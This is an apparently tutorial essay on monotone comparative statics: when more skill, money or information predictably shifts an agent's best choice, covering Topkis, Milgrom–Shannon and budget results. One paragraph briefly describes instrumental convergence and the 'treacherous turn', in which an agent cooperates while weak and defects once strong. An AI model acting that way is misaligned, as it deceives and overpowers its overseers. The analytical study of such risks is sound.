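# When more capability or resources predictably changes an agent's choices

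## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Comparative statics compares an agent's best choices before and after a condition of its problem changes. Economists use it to work out how a firm responds to cheaper inputs, or a household to a higher income, but the reasoning applies to anything that picks the best option open to it. The condition that changes can be the agent's capability, meaning how much skill, money, information or computing power it has. Monotone comparative statics, a body of theory about choice from ordered sets, covers the cases in which the best choice moves steadily in one direction as the condition increases. In other cases, the choice may jump, or move one way and later reverse.

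A freelance translator lives on her earnings and the income from her savings. An observer knows that she values money, that each further euro matters less to her than the one before, and that work tires her, but not what she wants the money for or how much she dislikes working. If she inherits money, the observer can still predict that she will not earn more from work than before, because each further euro now matters less to her. If she instead becomes a faster translator, the observer can predict that she will not earn less, because each further euro takes her less effort. The observer cannot tell whether she will work longer or shorter hours.

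Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, sets the inheritance case as an exercise. The worker's payoff is u(w + i) − e(i), where w is wealth, i is earned income, u is the value of money and e is the effort of earning. In a numerical example, money is measured in tens of euros a week, s is the pay for an hour's work, and the payoff is −1/(w + i) − i/(1600s). The second term subtracts 1/1600 for each of the i/s hours she works. Setting the derivative to zero gives i = 40√s − w. With no savings and pay of ten euros an hour, she works 40 hours a week and earns 400 euros. An inheritance that yields 100 euros a week reduces her earnings to 300 euros. If her pay rises to forty euros an hour instead, she works 20 hours and earns 800 euros.

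Whether the rise in pay shortens her week depends on the shape of u. If a logarithm replaces −1/(w + i), the effort cost is 1/40 per hour and she has the inheritance, the same rise lengthens her week from 30 hours to 37.5. The predictions about earnings hold for both shapes.

### The problem, and why calculus is too narrow a tool for it

The general problem has a set X of options, a capability parameter t, and a payoff f(x, t) that the agent gets from option x when its capability is t. The best-choice set M(t) contains every option in X that gives the highest payoff at t, including ties. The question is what an observer who knows only some features of f can predict about how M(t) changes as t grows.

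Strulovici and Weber, in *Generalized Monotonicity Analysis*, describe the implicit function theorem as the standard tool, short of computing the solutions outright, until order-based methods arrived. It works like this when x and t are single numbers. At a best choice inside the range of options, the slope of the payoff in x is zero. As t changes, the choice has to move so as to keep that slope at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to t and rearranging gives

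x′(t) = −(∂²f/∂x∂t) / (∂²f/∂x²).

If the payoff is strictly concave in x, so that its graph is a single smooth hill, the denominator is negative. The choice then rises with t exactly when ∂²f/∂x∂t is positive, which means that more capability raises the gain from a small increase in x.

The formula applies only when the payoff is twice differentiable and strictly concave and the best option is not at the edge of the range. Sarver shows why these conditions are restrictive with the example of a monopolist whose production costs change. Whether the change lowers the cost of one more unit depends only on the cost function, so demand should not affect the direction of the response. But to make profit concave, the analyst must also restrict demand, for instance by assuming that the price falls faster and faster as output grows, which Sarver considers unrealistic. Order-based methods give the same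 conclusion, that output does not fall when the cost of an extra unit falls, without any assumption about demand.

The formula is also local, meaning that it gives the response only to a very small change. Suppose an agent can stay out of some activity for a payoff of 0, or enter and run it at scale x for a payoff of tx − x²/2 − 2, where 2 is the fixed cost of entry. If it enters, the best scale is x = t, which gives a payoff of t²/2 − 2. So the agent stays out when t is below 2, is indifferent between scales 0 and 2 when t equals 2, and runs at scale t when t is above 2. The formula gives a slope of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, but it doesn't predict the jump from 0 to 2, which an observer would most want to foresee.

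The modern theory starts from Milgrom and Shannon (1994), *Monotone Comparative Statics*, which derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of best choices to be monotone in the parameters. The parameter does not have to vary continuously. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, compare two separate regimes, such as a tax and a subsidy, or two decision makers with related aims, such as a firm and a social planner. They construct a third problem between the two, and only this third problem has to be well behaved. Capability often increases in discrete steps, so the result is useful for comparing an agent with its replacement.

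### Order, lattice and strong set order

A choice can only go up if the options have an order. A partial order is a relation ≥ with three properties: every option is ≥ itself; if a ≥ b and b ≥ a, then a and b are the same option; and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c. It is called partial because it may leave some pairs unranked. For example, suppose each option is a spending plan, written as a pair of numbers, the first for equipment and the second for training. One plan is ≥ another if it spends at least as much on each. Then (3, 1) is above (2, 1), but (3, 1) and (1, 4) are unranked, because the first spends more on equipment and the second spends more on training.

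The meet of two options is the greatest option below both, and the join is the least option above both. When plans are lists of numbers compared place by place, the meet takes the smaller number in each place and the join takes the larger, so (3, 1) and (1, 4) have the meet (1, 1) and the join (3, 4). A lattice is an ordered set that contains the meet and join of every pair of its members. All plans with whole numbers from 0 to 5 in each place form a lattice. With a budget, the plans that remain may not form one. If a plan's numbers can add up to at most 5, (3, 1) and (1, 4) are both allowed, but their join adds up to 7.

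Since M(t) may contain several options, we also need to define when a whole set has moved up. Set B is above set A in the strong set order if, for any a in A and any b in B, their meet lies in A and their join lies in B. In the fixed-cost example, the best-choice set is {0} just below the threshold, {0, 2} at the threshold and {2.1} at t = 2.1, and each of these sets is above the one before. But {2, 4} is not above {1, 3}, although both its smallest and its largest member are bigger, because the meet of 3 and 2 is 2, which is not in {1, 3}. The order excludes this case because an agent whose best-choice set changed from {1, 3} to {2, 4} might pick 3 while weak and 2 once stronger. When options are single numbers and the strong set order holds, such a fall can happen only between two options that were tied for best both times.

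### Four ways capability can enter

Capability may raise the payoff of doing something, as the translator's speed does. It may also make more options available to the agent, give it better information, or make an action more likely to succeed. Or it may help the agent search its options better and look further ahead.

Most of these have a fixed place in the mathematics of decisions over time. In *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024), one parameter can affect the set of feasible actions, the payoff function, or the transition function, which gives the odds of each next state. It can also be the discount factor, the weight on a payoff one period away relative to a payoff now. Search is harder to place because a poor searcher fails to find the best option, so its behaviour need not lie in M(t). More computing power brings its behaviour closer to a best choice without changing which choices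 are best.

The direction of the effect depends on how the agent becomes more capable. The translator has the same goal in both cases, but extra money leads her to earn less, while greater skill leads her to earn more. An observer told only that she has become "more capable" could not predict whether her earnings will rise or fall.

Doubling an agent's budget gives it more options, but the new option set is not above the old one in the strong set order. For example, the agent can afford (5, 0) with a budget of 5 and (0, 10) with a budget of 10. The order requires the larger budget to cover the join of these two plans, (5, 10), but that costs 15. Theorems that need the option set to rise in this order do not apply directly, and the agent may well spend less on some things as it gets richer.

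Better information can make the same agent take an action more often or less often. Suppose an agent faces a loss of 3 with probability one half, and insurance against it costs 1. Without a forecast, the agent always insures, because the expected loss is 1.5. With a perfect forecast, it insures only when the loss is coming, which halves its purchases. If the insurance instead costs 2, the agent never buys it without a forecast and buys it half the time with one, so better information raises its purchases. Uncertainty needs separate treatment even when the agent has no forecast. An agent unsure of the state of the world maximises an average of its payoffs across states, and Quah and Strulovici (2012) point out in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* that this average can lack single crossing even when the payoffs in each state have it. Many monotone results rest on single crossing, which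 means that if moving to a higher option is better at some parameter value, it is also better at every larger value.

Foresight seems simpler, at least for a single investment. If a project costs 2 now and returns 3 next year, an agent takes it once its discount factor passes two thirds, and any more patient agent takes it too. But this threshold isn't enough to predict the choice when the agent must choose between that project and another whose returns arrive at a different time.

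### "More" is relative to an order

When the translator's pay rate rose, her earnings went up from 400 euros to 800 and her hours fell from 40 to 20. An observer who records her income would be right to report that skill makes her do more, and one who records her hours would be right to report that it makes her do less.

The choice of order matters more when there are several activities at once. Sarver gives an agent two activities, x and y, and the payoff 3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y². A higher t raises the return to both activities, but for t between 2/5 and 4 the best choices are x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6, so x rises with t and y falls. At t = 1 the agent does 0.5 of each, and at t = 3 it does about 2.17 of x and 0.17 of y. Amir and Rietzke split such a response into a direct effect, with the other activity held fixed, and an indirect effect through the interaction between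 activities. Here the direct effect raises both x and y. But the term (x + y)² makes each activity less worthwhile the more the agent does of the other, and the growth of x reduces y overall.

These choices are not monotone when compared coordinate by coordinate, because the pair at t = 3 is neither above nor below the pair at t = 1. They do increase with t throughout if the analyst reverses the order on y, so that a smaller y counts as higher. Total activity also increases with t, since x + y = (2t + 1)/3. Strulovici and Weber generalize this second approach by looking for functions of the choices that are monotone where the original variables are not.

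Reversing an axis is a legitimate technique. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, use it for two competing firms, each of which cuts output when the other expands. Once the analyst replaces one firm's output with its negative, the theorems for mutually reinforcing choices apply. The danger is choosing the order after seeing the answer. In the example with x and y, the analyst has to solve the problem first to learn that y is the axis to reverse.

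Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, showed why the freedom to choose the order matters. An equilibrium of a game is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Echenique proved that any game with at least two equilibria has some order in which the players' best responses rise together. The proof puts one equilibrium at the bottom and another at the top, with all other combinations between them and unranked against each other. The theory then predicts that play will fall between the lowest and highest equilibria, but in this order that range includes every combination. So a finding that behaviour is monotone in some order means little unless the analyst fixed the order beforehand, for a reason related to the question.

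Relabelling the options cannot always make an agent's choices monotone in capability. Suppose an agent choosing between options a and b, with no ties, picks a at low capability, b at middling capability and a again at high capability. No order makes these choices monotone, because the first switch requires b to rank above a and the second requires the reverse. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) give an exact test in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*. Leaving aside options with identical payoffs, an order that makes choices monotone from every menu exists if and only if, for each pair of options, the sign of the payoff difference changes in only one direction, if at all, as the parameter (here, capability) grows.

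The paper's example shows how easily a goal can fail the test. A parameter θ runs from −1 to 1, and three outcomes are worth 0, θ² + 1/2 and 2, so their ranking never changes. The agent chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the other two, which is worth 1. It takes the certain outcome when θ is below about −0.71, gambles in between, and returns to the certain outcome above about 0.71. This reversal occurs however the two options are ordered.

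Two prominent ideas in discussions of AI risk concern how growing capability affects an agent's choices. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Testing whether capability strengthens that tendency requires ranking options by the power they bring, where power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. At first this gives only a partial order, because an agent able to reach outcomes a and b cannot be ranked against one able to reach b and c. The treacherous turn is a scenario in which an agent cooperates while weak and stops once it is strong enough to prevail, so its best choice stays the same over a long stretch of growing capability and then changes abruptly.

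## When capability raises the payoff of doing more

Suppose an agent chooses how much effort x to put into a task, from the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its payoff is tx − x². The capability parameter t is the agent's skill, which sets the return to each unit of effort. Moving from 0 to 1 adds t − 1 to the payoff, from 1 to 2 adds t − 3, and from 2 to 3 adds t − 5. The agent therefore makes no effort while t is below 1 and moves up one level as t passes each of 1, 3 and 5, so its effort never falls as it becomes more skilled. At each of those three values, it is indifferent between two neighbouring levels.

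The levels are discrete, so the payoff has no derivative in x to set to zero. It is enough that each step up in x becomes more valuable as t grows.

### Increasing differences and single crossing

A payoff f(x, t) has increasing differences if, for any two options a < b, the gain f(b, t) − f(a, t) never falls as t grows. In the effort example, the gain is t(b − a) − (b² − a²), which rises with t. For a smooth payoff, the condition is equivalent to ∂²f/∂x∂t ≥ 0 everywhere. This is the same cross-derivative as in the implicit function theorem, but here the payoff need not be concave.

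The freelance translator's payoff has increasing differences in earnings whatever value she puts on money, because a faster worker gives up less time for each extra euro. The payoff does not always have increasing differences in hours. If money is worth −1/(w + i) to her and she has no savings, raising her hours from h₁ to h₂ at hourly pay s benefits her by (1/s)(1/h₁ − 1/h₂), which shrinks as her pay rises. If she instead values money logarithmically and has an inheritance, the benefit of the same extra hours grows with her pay.

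Single crossing is a weaker condition than increasing differences. It lets the gain from moving from a to a higher option b shrink as t rises, but a positive gain must stay positive and a zero gain must not become negative. For example, dividing the effort payoff by 1 + t² doesn't change the agent's choices, because at any given t it divides every option's payoff by the same positive number. But the gain from the step from 0 to 1 becomes (t − 1)/(1 + t²), which peaks at about 0.21 when t is about 2.4 and then declines towards zero, so increasing differences fails while single crossing still holds.

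Single crossing is enough for monotone choice when the options are numbers. To prove it, take two capability levels t₁ < t₂, and let a be a best option at t₁ and b a best option at t₂. If a ≤ b, the choice has not fallen. If a > b, then a is at least as good as b at t₁, so by single crossing it is at least as good at t₂, which makes a a best option at t₂ too. If a were strictly better than b at t₁, it would also be strictly better at t₂, which is impossible because b is best there. So b is also a best option at t₁. The choice can therefore fall only between options that tie for best at both levels, which the strong set order allows.

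The proof compares only two options at a time, so it works for any set of numbers the agent may have to choose from. Quah and Strulovici (2009) point out in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* that the converse also has a short proof. If the choice must rise with t for every option set, it must rise for every set of two, and for a set of two this requirement is the same as single crossing.

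One practical advantage of increasing differences is that an analyst can check it one step at a time, because the gain from a large move is the sum of the gains from the small ones. Checking each step is not enough for single crossing. Suppose a weak agent gains 3 by moving from 0 to 1 and a strong agent gains 1, while both lose 2 by moving from 1 to 2. Single crossing holds for each step, because both agents gain from the first and lose from the second. But moving straight from 0 to 2 gains the weak agent 1 and loses the strong agent 1, which violates single crossing.

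The other advantage of increasing differences is that it still holds after subtracting any cost that doesn't depend on t. This matters when an observer knows how skill raises the benefit of an activity but not what the activity costs the agent. Single crossing can fail when such a cost is subtracted. In the rescaled effort example, suppose the step from 0 to 1 carries an extra cost of 0.18. An agent choosing only between 0 and 1 now makes the effort when t is between about 1.7 and 3.9, but not when t is lower or higher. More generally, if the benefit of a step ever shrinks as t grows, an agent whose cost lies between the larger and smaller benefits takes the step at the lower t and refuses it at the higher one. The prediction that more capable agents do more therefore holds for every possible cost only if the benefit has increasing differences.

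### Several activities at once

When an agent chooses several activities together, capability also affects each activity indirectly, through the others. Suppose greater skill raises a workshop's return to both equipment and training. If trained staff get more out of equipment, investing in either one raises the return to the other. But if new machines make training less useful, the workshop may spend less on training.

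Supermodularity is the condition that rules out the second case. A payoff f is supermodular if, for any two plans a and b,

f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a ∧ b) + f(a ∨ b),

where a ∧ b is the meet and a ∨ b is the join. For the plans (3, 1) and (1, 4), with equipment written first, this means that raising equipment from 1 to 3 must be worth at least as much with 4 units of training as with 1. When plans are lists of numbers, Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodularity*, reduces the condition to a test of pairs: the payoff must have increasing differences between each activity and every other. For a smooth payoff, every cross-derivative between two activities must be zero or positive.

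Topkis's theorem, which goes back to work that Donald Topkis published in 1978, combines the two conditions. If the options form a lattice, the payoff is supermodular in the options at each t, and it has increasing differences between the options and t, then the best-choice set M(t) rises in the strong set order. In particular, when M(t) has a greatest and a least member, neither ever falls. The proof fits in one line. With t₁ < t₂, a best at t₁ and b best at t₂,

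0 ≤ f(a, t₁) − f(a ∧ b, t₁) ≤ f(a ∨ b, t₁) − f(b, t₁) ≤ f(a ∨ b, t₂) − f(b, t₂) ≤ 0.

The first and last inequalities hold because a and b are optimal at their own capability levels. The second follows from supermodularity and the third from increasing differences. Since the chain begins and ends at zero, every term is zero. So a ∧ b is also optimal at t₁, and a ∨ b is also optimal at t₂, as the strong set order requires.

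In Amir and Rietzke's terms, increasing differences makes the direct effect of capability positive, and supermodularity ensures that the indirect effect reinforces it.

### An activity that the agent drops and resumes

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates what happens without supermodularity. A translator with skill t decides whether to take small commissions (x = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether to take on a book (y = 1 if so, 0 if not). Her payoff is tx + (2t − 2)y − 5xy. Commissions add t. The book adds 2t, minus 2 for the preparation it requires. Doing both subtracts another 5 because the deadlines clash.

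| Plan | Payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | t is below 0 |
| Commissions only | t | t is between 0 and 2 |
| Book only | 2t − 2 | t is between 2 and 5 |
| Both | 3t − 7 | t is above 5 |

She takes commissions at low skill, drops them when her skill t passes 2, and takes them again when t passes 5. Yet greater skill always makes commissions more attractive if the rest of her work stays the same, because they add t to her payoff without a book and t − 5 with one. She drops them at t = 2 because she takes on the book, which cuts their value from 2 to −3. Adding them to the book is worthwhile only once t passes 5.

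The gain from any move to a larger plan rises with t, so the payoff has increasing differences. Supermodularity fails because the payoffs of doing neither and doing both add up to 5 less than the payoffs of the two single activities. But competition between activities doesn't always produce a reversal. If the clash reduced her payoff by 1 instead of 5, she would take commissions from t = 0, add the book at t = 1.5, and never drop either. If it reduced her payoff by c, she would drop commissions only while t is between 2 and c, which requires c to be more than 2.

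The theorem still does not apply if we reverse the axis for the book, so that not writing one counts as "more". Commissions and not writing a book are then complements, but greater skill makes one more attractive and the other less, so increasing differences fails. With three activities that all compete for the translator's time, reversing axes cannot even make every pair complementary, because reversing one activity leaves the other two in competition, and reversing two leaves those two in competition with each other.

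### The Milgrom–Shannon theorem and what is necessary

Topkis's conditions depend on the sizes of payoffs, whereas an agent's choices depend only on how it ranks its options. Milgrom and Shannon found the conditions that use rankings alone. Single crossing replaces increasing differences, and applies to any two plans of which one is above the other. Quasisupermodularity replaces supermodularity: for any plans a and b,

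if f(a ∧ b) ≤ f(a), then f(b) ≤ f(a ∨ b),

and the same holds with strict inequalities. In words, if it pays to add something to a small plan, it still pays to add it to a larger one. For example, a payoff that strictly rises with every activity is quasisupermodular even if the activities substitute for each other, because adding to any plan always pays. This gain in generality has a price, since adding a cost or a tax to a quasisupermodular payoff can destroy the property.

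The theorem also covers changes in S, the set of options open to the agent. The best choices rise whenever capability t rises, S rises in the strong set order, or both, if and only if the payoff is quasisupermodular in the options at every t and has single crossing between options and t. A larger budget does not raise S in the strong set order.

The "only if" part depends on how many option sets the prediction has to cover. Amir and Rietzke separate the two requirements. With the payoff fixed, best choices rise from any option set to any higher one if and only if the payoff is quasisupermodular. With the option set fixed, best choices rise with capability in every option set only if the payoff satisfies single crossing. Sets of two ranked options are enough to show that single crossing is necessary.

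The translator example shows why quasisupermodularity matters when the option set changes. At t = 3, if no publisher has offered her a book, she can take commissions or do nothing, and she takes commissions. If a contract then obliges her to write a book, she can do the book alone or the book and commissions. The contract has added the book to each option, so the option set has risen, but she chooses the book alone and gives up the commissions.

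If the option set stays fixed and only skill changes, quasisupermodularity is sufficient but not necessary for choices to rise with skill. When the clash lowers her payoff by 1, the translator's choices rise with t whether she chooses from all four plans or from any smaller lattice within them. But for t between 0 and 1 her payoff is not quasisupermodular, because commissions raise it on their own and do not raise it when added to a book. When two activities compete, the general guarantee no longer holds, and an observer has to check whether the competition is strong enough to reverse the choice in the case at hand.

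### Ranking whole plans instead of activities

The translator's four plans do have an order in which her choices never fall as t grows: neither, commissions only, book only, both. Each plan's payoff rises with t relative to that of every plan before it. For instance, the payoff from the book alone minus the payoff from commissions alone is t − 2, which is negative below t = 2 and positive above it. The plans therefore meet the test from Kartik and colleagues, which requires each payoff difference to change sign in only one direction, so her choices rise in this order whichever of these plans are available.

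The test also limits which orders an analyst may use. Kartik and colleagues rank option a above option b if the agent's preference between them shifts towards a as capability grows. Any order that makes choices monotone from every menu must agree with this ranking. The analyst can choose the order only for pairs in which one option beats the other at every capability level. The payoffs determine the rest of the order, so the analyst has much less room to pick one that gives a desired answer.

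This result does not use quasisupermodularity. *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) explains that it does not require choices to rise when the option set changes, and that its order ranks any two options the agent ever chooses from the same menu. The meet and join of two ranked options are the two options themselves, so there is no third plan to consider.

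The condition can also be stated without ordering the options. Leaving ties aside, it holds exactly when the agent picks each option, from any given menu, over a single unbroken range of capability. Once the agent switches away from an option, more capability never brings it back. The translator's choice of plans fits this rule because she never returns to doing commissions alone. She does return to taking commissions, but as part of a different plan, after a range of capability in which she works only on the book. Whether her behaviour counts as a reversal depends on whether the observer records whole plans or single activities.

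If capability multiplies a single quantity, that quantity never falls. Suppose the payoff is t·g(x) − c(x), where x may be a plan of any kind, g is what skill multiplies and c is everything else. Let a be best at t₁ and b best at t₂, with t₁ < t₂. Then

t₁g(a) − c(a) ≥ t₁g(b) − c(b) and t₂g(b) − c(b) ≥ t₂g(a) − c(a).

Adding the two gives (t₂ − t₁)(g(b) − g(a)) ≥ 0, so g(b) is at least as large as g(a). For the translator, g is x + 2y, which equals 0, 1, 2 and 3 for her four plans in turn. The argument doesn't require a lattice or restrict how the activities interact or what they cost. But the observer has to know what capability multiplies, and learns that the total rises but not which activities make it up.

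Kartik and colleagues study convex environments, where for any two options and any weights, some third option has the weighted average of their payoffs at every capability level. If the gain from switching between any two options in such an environment moves in only one direction as capability rises, then the payoff from option x at capability t must have the form g(x)k(t) + c(x) + h(t), where k also moves in only one direction and h(t) adds the same amount to every option's payoff.

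Single crossing also allows two scores, provided their relative weight shifts steadily as t grows. If there is a weakest and a strongest capability level, the agent's preferences at any level between them amount to a mixture of the preferences at those two extremes, with more weight on the strongest as capability grows. In one of the paper's applications, engineering students choose laptops. For single crossing to hold, a laptop's features must reduce to at most two totals, such as convenience and performance, and performance must matter steadily more as the coursework becomes more computational. An agent will generally violate single crossing on some menu if it has three separate concerns whose importance changes independently as it becomes more capable.

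### When the choice must strictly rise

Most of these results guarantee only that the choice does not fall. In the effort example, raising skill from 1.5 to 2.5 leaves effort at 1. Every step becomes more valuable to the agent, but the increase is too small to make it take the next one.

Kartik and colleagues also require that any two options tie at no more than one level of t. The agent's choice then never falls in the order they construct, however the agent breaks ties. The effort example meets this condition, since each pair of effort levels ties at exactly one value of t.

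For the choice to rise strictly, the agent must be able to make small adjustments. Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, obtain strict increases by strengthening single crossing to a condition on derivatives and using the first-order conditions. They treat problems with and without binding constraints. The simplest case has one choice, a smooth payoff and a best option a inside its range at t₁. The slope of the payoff at a is zero. If ∂²f/∂x∂t is strictly positive, the slope at a becomes positive when t rises, so a slightly higher option is now better than a. The new best choice cannot be lower than a either, because the one-dimensional theorem implies that a would then still be a best option, so it must be strictly higher. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) apply this reasoning to a seller's price and find that, when the cross-derivative is positive, the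 price rises strictly with a parameter that shifts demand.

If effort can take any value from 0 to 3, the best level is t/2, which rises strictly until it reaches 3 at t = 6 and stays there for higher t. A kink in the payoff can also hold effort constant below the upper limit. Suppose the agent loses an extra 2 for each unit of effort above 1, so that its payoff is tx − x² − 2(x − 1) once x exceeds 1. Its effort then stays at exactly 1 while t grows from 2 to 4. An observer who saw no change over this range might conclude that skill doesn't affect effort, even though the return to effort has doubled.

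### When the agent can choose any level in a range

Single crossing is necessary if the choice must rise whatever set of options the agent has, including sets with large gaps. A weaker condition is enough when the agent can pick any level in a range, as many agents can. Quah and Strulovici motivate this condition with a firm that chooses a plant's capacity and sells its product at a fixed price of 1. In an example with invented numbers, capacity costs 0.2 per unit. The firm can sell 10 units in a small market, where each costs 0.1 to make, or 12 in a larger market, where each costs 0.6 to make. In both markets, profit rises with capacity until the plant can meet demand, then falls by 0.2 for each idle unit, so the best capacity is 10 in the small market and 12 in the larger one.

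Suppose that suppliers offer only two sizes of plant, 7 and 20. In the small market the large plant earns 5 and the small one 4.9, so the firm builds the large plant. In the larger market the large plant earns 0.8 and the small one 1.4, so the firm builds the small plant. Single crossing fails for this pair of sizes, and the firm's choice falls as the market grows. If the firm could choose any capacity between 7 and 20, this failure would not affect its choice, because a capacity of 10 earns more than 20 in the small market and the firm would never choose 20 there.

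Quah and Strulovici's interval dominance order imposes the single-crossing requirement on two options a < b only if, at the lower value of the parameter, b is at least as good as every option from a up to b. This condition is sufficient for the best choice from every interval of options to rise with the parameter. It is also necessary if, at the higher value, a best option exists on every interval. The proof of the one-dimensional theorem works almost unchanged. If the old best option were above the new one, the agent could also have chosen anything between them, so the old one must have been at least as good as all of those options, and the requirement therefore applies to the pair.

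When payoffs are smooth, interval dominance holds if there is a positive function α(x) that never falls as x grows, and the slope of the new payoff at each x is at least α(x) times the slope of the old one. If α is constant, the payoffs also satisfy single crossing. If α varies, capability may magnify both gains and losses, provided it magnifies those at higher levels of activity at least as much as those at lower levels. Neither payoff needs to have a single peak. Quah and Strulovici use this test to show that a more patient agent never has reason to stop a project earlier, even when the project's returns change sign repeatedly.

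They also relax the requirement for an agent with unknown costs. If the observer knows that the cost rises with the level of activity, the benefit of moving from a to b has to grow with capability only for pairs where b at first had at least as large a benefit as every option from a up to b. If the cost might fall over some range, increasing differences must again hold in full.

### Comparing only a weak agent and a strong one

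For a comparison of just two agents, Amir and Rietzke give the exact condition. Let f₀ be the weak agent's payoff and f₁ the strong agent's. The strong agent's best choices are above the weak agent's, for every pair of option sets S₀ and S₁ with S₁ at least as high as S₀, if and only if

f₀(a ∧ b) ≤ f₀(a) implies f₁(b) ≤ f₁(a ∨ b),

with the same implication for strict inequalities. This has the form of quasisupermodularity, but with the weak agent's payoff on one side and the strong agent's on the other. Neither payoff has to be quasisupermodular by itself.

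Their third problem avoids checking this condition directly, which can be laborious. A payoff g lies between f₀ and f₁ if every move up that is a gain under f₀ is also a gain under g, and every move up that is a gain under g is also a gain under f₁, with strict gains remaining strict. The comparison holds if some payoff in between, possibly f₀ or f₁ itself, is quasisupermodular. In their example of a monopolist with several products and a planner who maximises social welfare, that payoff is welfare. The monopolist produces less of every good than the planner if extra output always adds at least as much to welfare as to profit and welfare is supermodular, even if profit isn't.

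Another of their examples compares a polluting firm that pays an emissions tax with one that receives a research subsidy. The firm's payoff with neither policy lies in between. The same reasoning works for an agent whose activities are complements at some baseline, if capability adds t·h(x, y) to the baseline payoff and h rises with both activities. An agent with negative t does no more of either activity than the baseline agent (ties aside), and an agent with positive t does no less, even if h makes the activities compete. The reasoning does not show which of two agents with positive t does more.

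In the translator's case, the payoff is quasisupermodular at every t above 5, because each activity then raises her payoff whether or not she does the other. At any such skill level she does at least as much of both activities as at any lower level. That guarantee doesn't cover the move from t = 1 to t = 3, when she switches from commissions alone to a book alone. An observer who compared only t = 1 and t = 6 would correctly find that she had added a book and kept her commissions, but would miss the skill levels in between at which she turns commissions down.

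## When the agent has more resources to spend

A larger budget gives the agent more plans to choose from without changing its payoff function f(x). The agent now maximises f(x) over B(m), the set of plans that cost at most m, so the budget m is the capability parameter. An activity is normal if the agent does more of it when its budget grows, and inferior if it does less. As in the earlier results, "more" means "at least as much".

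A larger budget does not raise the option set in the strong set order. For example, if two activities each cost 1 per unit, (2, 0) is affordable with a budget of 2 and (0, 3) with a budget of 3, but their join, (2, 3), costs 5, which exceeds the larger budget.

This problem doesn't arise with some kinds of extra resources. Quah (2003), in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, considers a firm that can buy any amount of most inputs but faces a limit on one of them. Raising that limit raises the option set in the strong set order, because the join of two plans uses only as much of the limited input as whichever plan uses more of it. If all the inputs are complements, the firm then uses no less of any of them. Under a budget, by contrast, activities compete for the same money even if they are complements in the payoff.

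With only two activities, an analyst can make a budget behave like a limit by describing each plan in terms of its amount of the first activity and its total cost. The plan (2, 0) becomes "2 units, cost 2" and (0, 3) becomes "0 units, cost 3". Their join is now "2 units, cost 3", which is the plan (2, 1), and their meet is "0 units, cost 2", which is (0, 2). The join is affordable with a budget of 3, and the meet with a budget of 2. *A generalization of monotone comparative statics* extends methods based on the value of a plan to nonlinear constraints.

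### Quah's way of comparing budgets

Quah (2007), in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, keeps the usual order on plans but relaxes the comparison of sets. Take any plan a from the smaller set and any plan b from the larger one, where a contains more of activity i than b does. Let v = b − (a ∧ b), the amounts by which b exceeds a. The larger set is above the smaller one for activity i if every such pair has some share s between 0 and 1 for which b − sv lies in the smaller set and a + sv lies in the larger one. Quah calls this the C-flexible set order.

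In the example, v is (0, 3). Moving a third of v, or one unit of the second activity, from the plan (0, 3) to the plan (2, 0) gives (0, 2), which costs 2, and (2, 1), which costs 3. The four plans are the corners of a parallelogram. The same step works for any two budgets at fixed prices, because if both plans use up their budgets, the part that moves only has to cost as much as the difference between the budgets. It also works if the price of an activity rises as the agent buys more of it.

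The payoff has to satisfy a matching condition: if a is at least as good as b − sv, then a + sv is at least as good as b, and the same holds for strict preference. Suppose a is a best plan with the small budget, b is a best plan with the large one, and b contains less of activity i than a does. The agent could afford b − sv with the small budget, so a is at least as good as b − sv, and by the payoff condition a + sv is at least as good as b. The agent can afford a + sv with the large budget, so a + sv is also a best plan, and it contains as much of activity i as a does. Therefore, if the agent never has ties, activity i never falls when the budget grows.

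Quah also proves that the condition on payoffs is necessary for activity i to rise for every pair of sets ranked in this way. Ordinary budget sets are only some of those sets, so a weaker condition may be enough for budgets alone.

### Why the payoff must be both supermodular and concave

It is sufficient, and simpler, to require that the payoff be supermodular, which makes the activities complements, and concave along any increase in the activities other than i. We can show this by comparing the gain from adding sv to a with the gain from adding it to b − sv. In the example, we compare the value of one more unit of the second activity at (2, 0) and at (0, 2).

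The two starting plans differ in two ways. At (2, 0) the agent has none of the second activity yet, whereas at (0, 2) it already has two units, so by concavity the extra unit is worth more at (2, 0). The agent also has more of the first activity at (2, 0), so by supermodularity the extra unit is worth more there for a second reason. In general,

f(a + sv) − f(a) ≥ f(a ∧ b + sv) − f(a ∧ b) ≥ f(b) − f(b − sv).

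The first inequality follows from supermodularity and the second from concavity.

If concavity fails, an activity can shrink as the budget grows, even when no activity lowers the return to another. Suppose x units of the first activity are worth x, while the second activity is worth nothing until the agent has three units of it, which are together worth 4. This payoff is supermodular because neither activity affects the return to the other. With a budget of 2, the agent chooses (2, 0). With a budget of 3, it chooses (0, 3), which is worth 4, over (3, 0), which is worth 3. With budgets of 4 and 5, it chooses (1, 3) and (2, 3). The first activity falls from 2 to 0 because three units of the second use the whole budget of 3, and it recovers as the budget grows further. The second activity never falls, as the theorem predicts, because the first has constant returns.

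Requiring the payoff to be concave in the other activities is a weaker condition than requiring it to be concave in all activities together. Suppose the payoff is xy, where x costs 1 per unit and y costs 3. Doubling both activities multiplies the payoff by four, so it is not concave in both together. But with either activity held fixed, the payoff is linear in the other, and therefore concave in it. Quah uses this payoff to show that the result allows increasing returns to scale. The agent spends half its budget on each activity, so both activities are normal. It chooses x = 6 and y = 2 with a budget of 12, and x = 12 and y = 4 with a budget of 24.

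### Cheap machines that a workshop gives up

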